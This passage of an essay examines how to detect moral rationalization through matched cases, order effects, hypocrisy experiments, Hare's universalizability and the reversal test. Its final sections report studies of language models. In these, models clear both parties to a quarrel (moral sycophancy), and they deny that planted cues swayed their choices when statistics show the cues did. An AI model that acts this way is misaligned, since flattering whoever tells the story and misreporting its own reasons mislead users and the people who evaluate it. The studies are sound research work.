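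The students' two scores hardly differed. The correlation between them was .98, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 24 of the 38 students gave exactly the same score both times. When asked whether race should count in such a decision, all the students wrote that it should not. But their answers still depended on which man they read about first. The table gives average scores for consequentialism, with zero as the average of the whole group.

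| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals who read about Tyrone first | −0.45 (Tyrone) | −0.51 (Chip) |
| Liberals who read about Chip first | 0.19 (Chip) | 0.19 (Tyrone) |
| Conservatives who read about Tyrone first | 0.50 (Tyrone) | 0.26 (Chip) |
| Conservatives who read about Chip first | −0.18 (Chip) | −0.10 (Tyrone) |

Liberals who considered Tyrone's case first rejected sacrificing him, and then rejected sacrificing Chip too. Liberals who considered Chip's case first were more accepting of sacrificing him, and remained so when they considered Tyrone's. Conservatives showed the opposite tendency, but not reliably.

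In the earlier notation, with *r* for the relevant facts, a liberal's first verdict is *V*(*r*, Tyrone) or *V*(*r*, Chip), and on average these differ. The second verdict is nearly the same as the first, so the difference between them is about zero whichever story came first. A researcher who only looked for people changing their minds would therefore conclude that race had no influence. Comparing the first verdicts of people who got different stories first gives 0.19 − (−0.45), a gap of 0.64 standard deviations.

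Separate evaluation can therefore detect a bias that joint evaluation conceals. If asked about the friend and the rival in the same afternoon, the manager will probably say that both deserve a warning or that neither does. The answer may depend on which employee came up first.

The students' consistency suggests that they sincerely believed race was irrelevant, although they may also have wanted to avoid looking racist. Either way, their stated value determined their second verdict but not their first.

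The carry-over among the 38 students is very strong, but some of it is trivial. Half of the questions after each story were the general statements, worded identically both times, so students only had to remember what they had just written to answer them consistently.

The evidence that students had a bias to carry over from their first answer to their second is weaker than it looks. The statistical test has 68 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left after fitting the model. That is possible with 76 answers but too many for 38 people, so the analysis seems to have treated each student's two answers as independent. Since the second answer was nearly a copy of the first, this would about double the apparent strength of the evidence. Correcting for it raises the p-value for the effect of politics from .032 to about .13. Most of the evidence that liberals judged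 the two men differently therefore comes from Study 1a, which used the same two stories with different students.

A much larger study offers some independent support for the carry-over. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, a choice that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same programmes by how many people will die, so the programme that saves 200 becomes one in which 600 die.

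Among philosophers who saw only one wording, or saw it first, 79% took the gamble when the text counted deaths and 32% when it counted people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Everyone then judged a similar problem, about a nuclear accident or the disease, in the opposite wording, and their second answers moved partway toward the answers people had given under the first wording. The shift may have been partial because the stories differed and the match was harder to see. It was in the same direction as in Study 2, so comparing each person's two answers would have understated the effect of the wording.

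The two wordings might not be equivalent if, as the psychologist David Mandel suggests, people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", because the certain option would then be better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, in that case, the wording should have had the same effect the second time, and experts who knew the problem should have taken the numbers as exact, but neither happened.

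### When seeing both cases changes the verdict

Carry-over depends on people accepting that the cases match. Barak-Corren and colleagues chose a pair of cases that people are torn about. In their "divert" case, you can flip a switch that sends a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In their "drop" case, a switch opens a trapdoor under a large man, whose body stops the boxcar before it kills five. The doctrine of double effect separates the two cases because it holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. Dropping the man uses his body to stop the boxcar, while the worker's death is a side effect of diverting it.

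In the first experiment, with 300 people recruited online, 75.5% of those who saw only the divert case said they would flip the switch, compared with 41% of those who saw only the drop case. A third group saw both emergencies at once and had time to flip at most one switch. In this group, 45% chose to drop the man, 18.1% to divert the boxcar and 37.2% to do nothing.

Much of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% would happen even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that everyone willing to drop a man to save five would also divert the boxcar to save three, and picks the option that saves more lives when both are available. Then 41% should choose the drop, 34.5% should divert and 24.5% should do nothing. The share who actually diverted was about 16 percentage points lower than this predicts, and the difference went mostly to doing nothing. It seems that some people who would readily have diverted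 the boxcar refused to harm anyone once the trapdoor was also an option.

Barak-Corren and colleagues attribute this to which principles people can put into words. "Do no harm" and "save the most lives" are easy to state, but few people can state the doctrine of double effect, even when their separate verdicts fit it. On their account, people faced with both cases look for a principle they can defend and judge by it. In a further experiment, people rated diverting as more moral than dropping when they saw only one case (6.0 against 5.0 on a ten-point scale), but slightly favoured dropping when they compared the two (p = .035).

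The researchers take this as evidence against Haidt's view that people mostly come up with principles after reaching a verdict, because here the search for a principle seems to have changed the verdict. That is a fair reading, though they inferred the principles from people's choices and didn't observe the reasoning. The result also complicates the use of joint evaluation as a test. People may answer consistently despite a bias, as in Study 2, or because they adopted a principle on the spot that they would not have followed earlier.

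### Philosophers and the principles they endorse

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether training in argument protects people from this by giving professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. One pair was "Switch", which resembles the divert case, and "Push", in which you shove a man in front of the boxcar with your hands. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. Some philosophers interpret this effect as moral learning.

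The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed. At the end, the researchers asked them whether using one person's death as a means to save several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of those who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas favored the same answer, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Philosophers with doctorates who specialized or claimed competence in ethics also showed a gap, at 62% against 29%.

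In Schwitzgebel's explanation, people who see Push first call it bad and then judge Switch more harshly to match, while people who see Switch first accept it but still condemn Push. The doctrine of double effect justifies treating the two cases differently, so philosophers who see Switch first find the doctrine more attractive. On this account, the order of the cases determines the philosophers' verdicts, and they then endorse a principle that fits. He concludes that their skill lies partly in choosing principles to rationalize verdicts they reached in the same way as everyone else.

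Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's account, asked how this differs from finding the principle that must underlie our judgments about cases, which some philosophers consider the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel allows that a rationalization can be sound. But he answered that if philosophers' endorsements change with something they themselves would not accept as a reason, then consistent adherence to principle isn't driving most of their verdicts.

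The 2015 study tried to create the conditions in which expertise was most likely to help. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer as the other participants, but their order effects were no smaller. Nor were the effects smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Across all participants, Switch averaged 3.2 on a seven-point scale of badness when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed such order effects in philosophers.

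The effect on principles did not replicate. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing the other case first. The difference was not reliable and was in the opposite direction from the original effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the questionnaire had changed and that only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original. Those 66 showed no effect either, but a 16-point gap could go undetected in a sample that small.

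Other results did suggest that cases influence principles. Some participants saw a trapdoor version in place of Push. The doctrine of double effect treats the two alike, since the man's death is a means in both, but people find pushing much worse. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push and 50% after seeing the trapdoor version (p = .005). Perhaps they reacted to the physical contact and then picked whichever of the principles offered would justify their reaction. We would expect this pattern from rationalization, but philosophers showed no reliable difference on the same question. Together, the two studies provide strong evidence that order affects experts' verdicts, but much weaker evidence that it affects the principles they endorse.

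### Judging oneself and judging others

Psychologists have also tried to detect self-interest, the most familiar motive for rationalizing. In a procedure devised by Daniel Batson and colleagues, which *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* adapts for use online, people divide a short task and a long, tedious one between themselves and a stranger. They can choose directly or flip a coin in private. Nobody can tell whether a particular person cheated, but researchers can estimate how many did from the group's results. If 75% of the people who flip a coin report winning the short task, when a fair coin would give it to 50%, then about half of the losers must have ignored the result.

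Cheating on a coin flip shows that someone failed to act fairly, but not that they excused themselves, because they may know it was unfair. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno therefore used a design that also asks for judgments of fairness. Some people assign themselves the easier task and rate how fairly they acted, while others watch someone else do the same and rate that person's fairness. In 2007 they reported that participants in an experiment with 76 people were more forgiving of the selfish choice when a member of their own group made it than when an outsider did.

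In a follow-up, people stopped judging themselves more leniently than others when the researchers constrained their thinking, according to News@Northeastern's *Moral Hypocrisy is Deliberative, Finds Northeastern University Researcher* (2008). If people need spare mental capacity to go easy on themselves, then the excuse comes from reasoning, and the first reaction is fairer. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, an experiment from 2025, also reports that the gap between people's judgments of themselves and of others almost vanished under mental load. But the gap doubled in people whose self-control the researchers had first worn down, and the differences between groups are so large by the standards of psychology that researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

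In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the 2007 experiment online with 610 people and did not get the original result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants guessed the number of dots on a screen, received a meaningless label as "overestimators" or "underestimators", and chatted in groups of four. Someone then had to assign an easy eight-minute puzzle and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. On the whole, participants thought that outsiders had assigned the tasks as fairly as they themselves or their own group had. Only people who identified strongly with their new group favoured it. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2007 study and marks it as failed.

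The failure to find a double standard may be more informative than it seems. The researchers excluded participants who had given themselves the harder task, so everyone who rated their own choice had chosen selfishly. The people rating others presumably included some who would have taken the harder task and might have judged more severely. That difference should have produced an apparent double standard even if everyone judged themselves and others by the same standard.

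Robertson and colleagues did find a bias when the groups mattered to participants. In a second experiment, 606 Democrats and Republicans rated the same choice as less fair when someone from the other party made it. The matched cases are a valid test here because party has nothing to do with who gets the logic problems.

People do not always favour themselves. *Moral Hypercrisy in Close Relationships* (Weiss and Burgmer, 2021) found that people can judge those close to them more leniently than they judge themselves. Researchers who look only for selfish double standards would miss this pattern.

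*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes a way to test the same person twice without the first answers influencing the second. Sixty-one people chose between larger and smaller profits, where the larger ones meant more electric shocks for a stranger. At least a week later, without being told that the choices were the same, they rated how much blame someone else deserved for taking the larger profit. Many blamed others for what they had done themselves. However, the study compares people's actions with their moral judgments, so weakness of will could explain the mismatch. People may have thought that taking the profit was wrong and taken it anyway.

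### How often would people have changed their answer anyway?

A person may also give different answers for no particular reason. The noise floor is how often a verdict changes when someone asks the identical question again. Suppose people give their usual answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer 10% of the time. If asked twice, they will contradict themselves in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of cases. A flip rate of 18% between matched cases would then be no evidence that the difference between the cases affected their answers.

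None of these experiments measured the noise floor by asking the same people the identical moral question again after a delay. They could do without this because they compared groups. Random slips affect both groups alike, so they make the difference between averages less precise but don't bias it toward either side. In the disease problem, if 79% of philosophers choose the gamble under one wording and 32% under the other, the wording must decide the answer for at least 47 in every 100.

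We can't tell from that estimate which 47 they were. To accuse a particular person, we would need to know how steady that person's answers are, which is hard to measure in people. They remember what they said if the second question comes too soon, as the students in Study 2 surely did, and they may have honestly changed their minds if it comes much later.

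## When is inconsistency evidence of rationalization and not of something else?

The manager who excused the friend's lateness but warned the rival may not have been rationalizing. Perhaps the warning was a slip on a bad day, or the manager has never decided what to think about lateness. Perhaps the rival's lateness left a customer waiting. The manager may openly value loyalty to friends and find it hard to weigh against fairness, or a colleague who notices the inconsistency may have heard a garbled version of one of the stories. Any of these would produce the same two verdicts as rationalization, so the colleague needs more evidence than the verdicts to tell which explanation is right.

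### Slips and unsettled views

The colleague can check for a slip by asking the identical question again to measure the manager's noise floor, but some cases produce more noise than others. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four language models thousands of disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers repeated the identical prompts before they changed anything. When a model's verdict on a dispute varied across these repeats, it also tended to flip when the dispute was changed, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. A judge may be steady on easy cases and nearly random on hard ones, so repeating every case is safer than repeating a few and applying their average noise to the rest.

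A judge who decides similar cases differently may simply have no settled view. That isn't rationalization, and the inconsistencies should go in both directions. But a preference can also most easily determine a verdict when the judge's view is unsettled. If a manager has no firm opinion about lateness, friendship with the employee could determine the verdict every time, and the inconsistencies would then favour friends.

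People also change their minds for good reasons between one question and the next, and returning to the first case can test for this. A manager might excuse a friend on Monday and warn a rival for the same conduct on Tuesday. If the manager became stricter in between, they should now want to warn the friend too. If they excuse the friend again on Wednesday, a change to stricter standards can't explain why they warned the rival.

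### Facts that change in the retelling

Some role swaps also change who tells the story, and people telling their own side choose which details to mention. If the rival's version includes a sick child, a manager who judges the two versions differently may be responding to the child rather than rationalizing.

A small change in wording can change the moral facts of a case. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) rewrote 30 short moral scenarios so that the wording stayed close but the meaning changed. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". Someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves became someone who always pays them off before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from 3.70 to 3.81. Anyone who mistook the new versions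 for paraphrases would have called the people inconsistent and the model consistent, even though the people had noticed a moral difference. Testers can guard against this mistake by having readers who don't know the test's purpose list the facts in each version, and discarding any pair whose lists differ.

The layout of a question can also produce what looks like favouritism. If party A always comes first, a judge who leans toward the first option will seem to favour A. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by presenting each choice in both orders. Sensitivity to order and siding with a party are separate problems. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training reduced how often a model's verdict changed with the order of the options from 14.3% of pairs to 6.6%, but the model's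 moral sycophancy, its habit of siding with whoever tells the story, hardly changed (45.3% before and 44.0% after).

### Must like cases get like verdicts?

The objection that the cases differ in some way the tester missed is harder to answer. Uhlmann and colleagues anticipated it by asking people beforehand which facts about a victim should count. The timing matters because someone who has just been caught in an inconsistency can nearly always find a difference. But nobody can list every relevant feature in advance, and philosophers disagree about how fully people must be able to explain why they judge two similar cases differently.

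The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgments are universalizable, which means that anyone who makes one commits themselves to the same judgment about every situation of the same general kind. *Richard Hare*, an introduction to his work, gives the example of someone who says it is wrong for you to break a promise to them, but not for them to break the same promise to you in the same situation with the roles reversed. Hare would say that this person has reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that the mere fact that one of us is me and the other is you can't justify different verdicts, but a general feature that only one of us has might.

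This seems to leave the manager a loophole, because "employees who compete with their boss for promotion" describes a general feature. Hare tried to close such loopholes with a role swap. In his 1963 example, B wants to jail A over an unpaid debt, as the law allows, but B also owes money to C. If B says that he *ought* to jail A, he accepts a principle under which C ought to jail B, and he probably won't want that. Hare thought the argument holds even if B owes nobody anything, because B must still accept that he ought to be jailed if he were in A's situation. In the same way, the manager would have to accept a warning from a boss who saw the manager as a rival. The argument doesn't work against a fanatic who sincerely accepts such consequences.

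Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of moral principles, called his own conclusions the "mirror image" of Hare's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). His version of particularism holds that good moral thinking doesn't depend on a supply of principles. In his own entry in the same encyclopedia, *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case, a reason against it in another, and irrelevant in a third. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour if the point is to protest against a law that intrudes on private life. A star salesman's good results may excuse his lateness in most offices, but make it worse in one where the juniors copy him.

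For Dancy, a person's judgments are consistent if they could all be true together. "The friend's lateness was fine" and "the rival's lateness was not" could both be true, so he would not call the manager inconsistent on that evidence alone. He also describes several views of what the manager owes the colleague. A generalist, who thinks moral thought needs principles, might demand a principle that separates the cases. A particularist might ask only for a reason, and some philosophers would accept that a difference exists even if the manager has no idea what it is.

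If we always accepted that last reply, no flip could ever count against anyone. Dancy discusses a related worry, that people acting in bad faith can always find some difference between their own case and a plain duty. He recommends looking again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case, and admits that this isn't infallible. This is good advice for a conscientious person, but if Kunda is right that people don't notice how one-sided their search for reasons is, a rationalizer who looks again will probably find the same excuse.

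Hare and Dancy disagree less about matched cases than this suggests. Dancy reports that everyone in the debate thinks two cases must differ in some relevant way to deserve different verdicts. If only the names change, neither philosopher could defend a flip. Particularism also becomes harder to use as a defence as flips accumulate. One unexplained flip could reflect a subtle difference that the manager senses but can't express. If dozens of pairs flip, mostly in the friend's favour, the manager needs a subtle difference in every pair, and most of those differences have to favour the friend.

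### Trying the excuse on a new case

When someone names a difference between two cases, the tester can check whether they believe it matters. Paulo's *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019) starts from Campbell and Kumar's account of consistency reasoning. On that account, someone who notices an inconsistency can propose a relevant difference between the cases instead of revising a verdict, but then has to test that difference in a new case.

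Paulo illustrates this with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit, but don't think they must give up luxuries to feed a starving child far away. To test whether the difference lies in how many other people could help the starving child, Singer imagines other people at the pond who do nothing. If we still think we must wade in, the number of possible helpers can't explain our different verdicts. Similarly, when the manager says that the rival had already had two informal warnings, the colleague can ask whether the manager would write up a friend who had also had two.

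Paulo takes another safeguard from the courts. Common-law judges can decline to follow an earlier ruling by adding a condition to its rule, but the narrower rule must still justify the earlier decision. "Results matter, unless I have already warned you twice" meets this requirement because it still excuses the friend. But "results matter, unless you are after my job" also meets it, so the manager's exception must also hold up in new cases.

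In the example Paulo discusses most fully, a mother revises her verdict about whether to help a fugitive. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, had collapsed snow-blind at her family's door. She first concluded that they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would kill them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The thought of a family handing Marius over repelled her, she could see no relevant difference between the two young men, and she decided to help Jan. Someone who gives up a convenient verdict at such a risk is doing the opposite of rationalizing. The swap is an imperfect test, though, because it changes both who needs help and whose family is in danger, so we can't tell which change altered her verdict.

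Conflicting values can also look like inconsistency. In occupied Paris, a student asked the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French forces. Paulo points out that the student was torn but not inconsistent, because both options seemed right to him in a single case. Inconsistency in Paulo's sense requires two cases that are alike in the relevant ways, and two responses that would exclude each other if the cases were the same.

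But suppose the student advised one friend to stay with his mother and another, in the same position, to go and fight. When two values are almost evenly balanced, a trivial detail can tip the decision. A tester can check whether the values explain his advice by varying the stakes. If one friend has a brother at home who could look after their mother, the student should be more willing to advise him to go. If his advice depends on which friend is asking, whatever the stakes, the balance of values doesn't explain it.

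### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, designed a matched case that changes the direction of a proposal instead of the people involved. It is meant to detect status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3% chose to keep theirs and 5.8% chose the reliable service. Some customers may have adapted to the service they had, but it is suspicious that each group so strongly preferred its own.

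Bostrom and Ord's main example is a medically safe way to make everyone more intelligent. Opponents worry that people would get bored more quickly, compete harder or invent more dangerous weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these opponents whether it would be good to make everyone slightly *less* intelligent. The same worries seem to count in favour of the reduction if it would mean less boredom and less dangerous weapons, but most opponents would probably reject it too.

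Let *G*(*x*) be how good the overall consequences are when average intelligence is *x*, let *x*₀ be today's level, and let *d* be a small change. Someone who rejects both proposals believes that

*G*(*x*₀ + *d*) < *G*(*x*₀) and *G*(*x*₀ − *d*) < *G*(*x*₀).

Rejecting both an increase and a decrease implies that today's level is at or very near a peak, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Only a few of the possible levels can be peaks, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who rejects both changes should explain why, and that if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

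The tester becomes suspicious here when someone opposes both an increase and a decrease, because a reason for opposing an increase will often be a reason for favouring a decrease. This differs from a role swap, where a changed verdict raises suspicion.

Bostrom and Ord consider four answers to the challenge and think that all four fail for intelligence. Evolution may have set the current value well, as it probably did for the size of the human heart relative to the body. Changing may be too burdensome, which could justify the United States in keeping its old units of measurement. The change may be too risky. Or we may owe benefits only to people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, not to new, cleverer people whom the change might create.

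They add a second reversal to strengthen the point. In this scenario, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors use a permanent gene therapy to make up the loss. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this. If the higher level of intelligence is good when we reach it this way, it is hard to see why its consequences would be bad when we reach it directly.

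Bostrom and Ord describe most of the test's limits. It works only for things that can increase or decrease by degrees. It applies only to beliefs about consequences, so someone who thinks that altering embryos violates the embryos' rights can ignore it. It is also less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Sometimes the status quo is best, at least once we count the cost of leaving it. If everyone grew four inches taller, we would need new clothes and buildings and gain very little.

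The argument from coincidence is also weaker when somebody has deliberately adjusted the value. If the manager settled on ten minutes' grace for latecomers after trying five and then twenty, we should expect the manager to reject both a shorter and a longer period. An opponent of a change can also pass Bostrom and Ord's test without being right. They note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much control, seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children. He may therefore pass the test whether or not he is right about parents.

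### Four signs to look for together

Each honest explanation of inconsistency predicts a somewhat different pattern of verdicts and reasons. Four signs, taken together, fit rationalization better than they fit most of these explanations.

1. **The flip rate is above the noise floor.** Slips alone would not cause this.
2. **The flips favour one party.** Slips and unsettled views should produce flips in both directions.
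3. **The judge drops the cited principle in the matched case.** The manager says that results matter when excusing the friend, but doesn't mention the rival's equally good results. Someone torn between two values would probably mention them and explain why something else outweighed them.
4. **The judge denies that the changed feature mattered.** If the manager says, "Yes, I go easier on my friends", that is open favouritism, but the stated reason no longer leaves out what settled the verdict.

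A liar would show all four signs. A relevant difference that the tester missed could also produce the first three. It could produce the fourth too if the judge responds to the difference but can't name it.

Few studies look for all four. Blandfort and colleagues measured three of them in language models. They gave models three sets of questions, including one about which of two groups to save. They then added a cue favouring one side, such as "I personally would prefer to save" that group, or a matching cue for the other side. On average, a cue shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points, far more than repeating the questions did. In two of the three sets, models that had seemed neutral were easier to sway in one direction than the other in about 40% of the conditions. Sometimes a cue pushed a model's choices the opposite way. When asked afterward, the model recognized the cue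 but denied that it had made any difference in 78% of these trials.

Some of those denials may be true. A statistical shift shows that the cue changed some choices in a condition, but not which ones, and the model might have given many of the same answers without it. The denials also varied by model. When cues backfired on DeepSeek in the group-saving task, it said in 92% of trials that they had affected it. That task asked only for the letter A or B, so the models stated no principle that they could later drop. The results are good evidence that cues influence some models in ways they don't report, but to show rationalization we would also need the reasons the models give for their choices.

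### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher writes 200 stories in which someone breaks a workplace rule. Each story has two versions, one where the culprit belongs to party A and one where the culprit belongs to party B. A judge rules on all 400 versions, seeing the two versions of each story in separate sessions.

| | Approves when B does it | Condemns when B does it |
|---|---|---|
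| **Approves when A does it** | 90 | 50 |
| **Condemns when A does it** | 10 | 50 |

The judge treats both parties alike in 140 pairs and flips in the other 60, so the flip rate is 60/200, or 30%. The judge approves of 140 acts by A (70%) and 100 acts by B (50%), so the directional asymmetry is 20 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain this asymmetry, the researcher uses McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers. It ignores the pairs that didn't flip, because they show no preference. If the judge had no preference, each flip would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. With *b* flips favouring A and *c* favouring B, the statistic is

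(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (50 − 10)² / 60 = 26.7.

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Fair coin tosses would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a million tries. If the flips had split 30 to 30, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the statistic would be zero.

The researcher also presents identical stories twice, and the judge's two answers disagree 10% of the time. Noise alone should therefore produce about 20 flips among the 200 pairs, about 10 in each direction. The 10 flips that favour B match this, but the 50 that favour A are about 40 more than expected from noise.

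McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the researcher had made the 200 stories by lightly rewording 20 originals, a single odd reaction could appear ten times, and 26.7 would be much weaker evidence than it would be with independent pairs.

### From a pattern to a probability

It is tempting to conclude that the judge is almost certainly rationalizing, because chance would so rarely produce these results. But the test rules out only chance. To estimate the probability of rationalization, the researcher also needs to know how common it is among judges like this one, and how often other judges would show the same pattern. Bayes' rule combines these numbers. If *R* stands for rationalizing and *E* for the pattern of signs, then

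P(*R* | *E*) = P(*E* | *R*) P(*R*) / [P(*E* | *R*) P(*R*) + P(*E* | not *R*) P(not *R*)].

Again with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of such judges rationalize on this kind of question, and that 70% of those who do show the pattern. Among the rest, 10% show it for some other reason. Then

P(*R* | *E*) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64.

In other words, 20 of 100 judges rationalize, and 14 of those 20 show the pattern. Of the 80 who don't rationalize, 8 also show it. So 14 of the 22 judges with the pattern, or about 64%, are rationalizing.

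Now suppose the researcher matched the cases carelessly. The stories might make A's members sound like junior staff, for example, and many people excuse juniors more readily. If such differences raise the share of honest judges who show the pattern from 10% to 35%, or 28 of the 80, the probability of rationalization falls from more than half to 14/42, or 0.33.

Asking people beforehand whether seniority matters, and then rewriting the stories, would help much more than collecting more data. With 2,000 pairs in the same proportions, McNemar's statistic would rise to 267, but the new stories would contain the same missed difference.

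The result also depends on what the researcher believed at the start. Someone who thought that half of such judges rationalize would raise the probability that this one does from 0.5 to 0.88 on the same evidence. This is a good reason to be careful about applying the test to political opponents, whom we tend to suspect already.

If the pattern doesn't appear, the probability of rationalization falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. With the original false positive rate of 10%, 6 of the 20 rationalizers and 72 of the 80 others show no pattern, so 6 of those 78 are rationalizers.

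Even perfectly consistent behavior can have more than one explanation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a published scenario that tempts language models into insider trading. When researchers varied morally irrelevant details, three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B) committed no violations in 27,000 trials. The models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned in training to recognize this scenario and refuse. Repeating the scenario can't show which explanation is right, so the main study used new scenarios with no published answer.

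## Do language models change their moral verdicts when sides are swapped or the story is retold?

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, readers judge a quarrel from one person's account, with verdicts such as "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". Someone who asks a chatbot to judge a quarrel also tells only one side. A researcher can therefore have the other party tell the story and check whether the chatbot still blames the same person.

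### Clearing both parties

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 1,591 role swaps of this kind from a set of 2,000 posts whose narrators the forum had judged not at fault. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the posts in which the other person was clearly at fault and rewrote them from that person's point of view. In one post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her she knew nothing. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid."

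The researchers gave 11 models each version separately and told them to answer only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's abbreviations for the two verdicts. If the mother is at fault, a consistent judge has to clear the daughter and blame the mother. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did this, but GPT-4o cleared both.

A model's score is the share of pairs in which it clears both the narrator of the original post and the narrator of the rewritten one. On average, the 11 models tested, all since superseded, told both parties that they were not wrong in 48% of conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and the small Llama 3 8B in 68%.

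A model that clears the mother might be applying a strict standard for how daughters should treat their parents. If it also clears the daughter in the second story, that standard can't explain both answers. Cheng and colleagues call clearing both sides moral sycophancy.

Random errors can't explain the average score. If a model judged each story correctly except for random errors with probability *s*, it would clear both parties in *s*(1 − *s*) of pairs, which is at most 25%. Even the lowest score, 15%, would require errors on about 18% of stories. The model would also blame both parties as often as it cleared both, but the score doesn't count those pairs.

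A general reluctance to call anyone an asshole is harder to rule out. A model that cleared every narrator would score 100%, whoever was asking. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person as a possible remedy, which provides a partial check. If models clear both parties mainly to please the user, the rate should drop sharply once the user is no longer a party to the quarrel. It fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for a larger Llama model. The third-person stories presumably still favoured whoever had told them, so these models may have been responding to a one-sided story or may be lenient. Their verdicts fit the term "moral sycophancy" well, but may not come from a tendency to please the user.

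We also don't know how people would do on this test, because the forum's readers never saw the rewritten posts. Cheng and colleagues write that humans would endorse only one side of each conflict, but people who read only the mother's version might judge her more kindly too.

### Problems with the swapped stories

A role swap can fail because the new narrator's version contains different facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) audited the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful pairs, the measured rate of moral sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. This was a five-week student project, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. But Wang's 66% for the model DeepSeek V3 is very close to the 65% in the original paper, and automatic rewriting could plausibly lose details.

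The paper's appendix suggests another problem. The instruction printed there tells GPT-4o to change "Am I the asshole?" into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?". If GPT-4o followed this literally, both versions would ask about the same person. The mother would be asking whether her daughter was wrong, and a model that answered "Not the Asshole" both times would be consistent. Most of the rewritten posts printed in the paper correctly ask about the new narrator, but any that don't would make the models look more sycophantic than they are.

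Moral sycophancy, defined broadly enough to include plain leniency, probably explains most of the double verdicts, and facts that changed when the stories were rewritten explain some of the rest. The main test can't show rationalization because it asks for a verdict without a reason.

Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and found a rate of 49%. This may mean that reasoning first helps a model judge consistently, but DeepSeek also trained R1 and V3 differently. When Wang varied the prompts, sycophancy was most evident where the model was already uncertain, as we would expect if it had no settled view.

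### The same model in an app and through a programming interface

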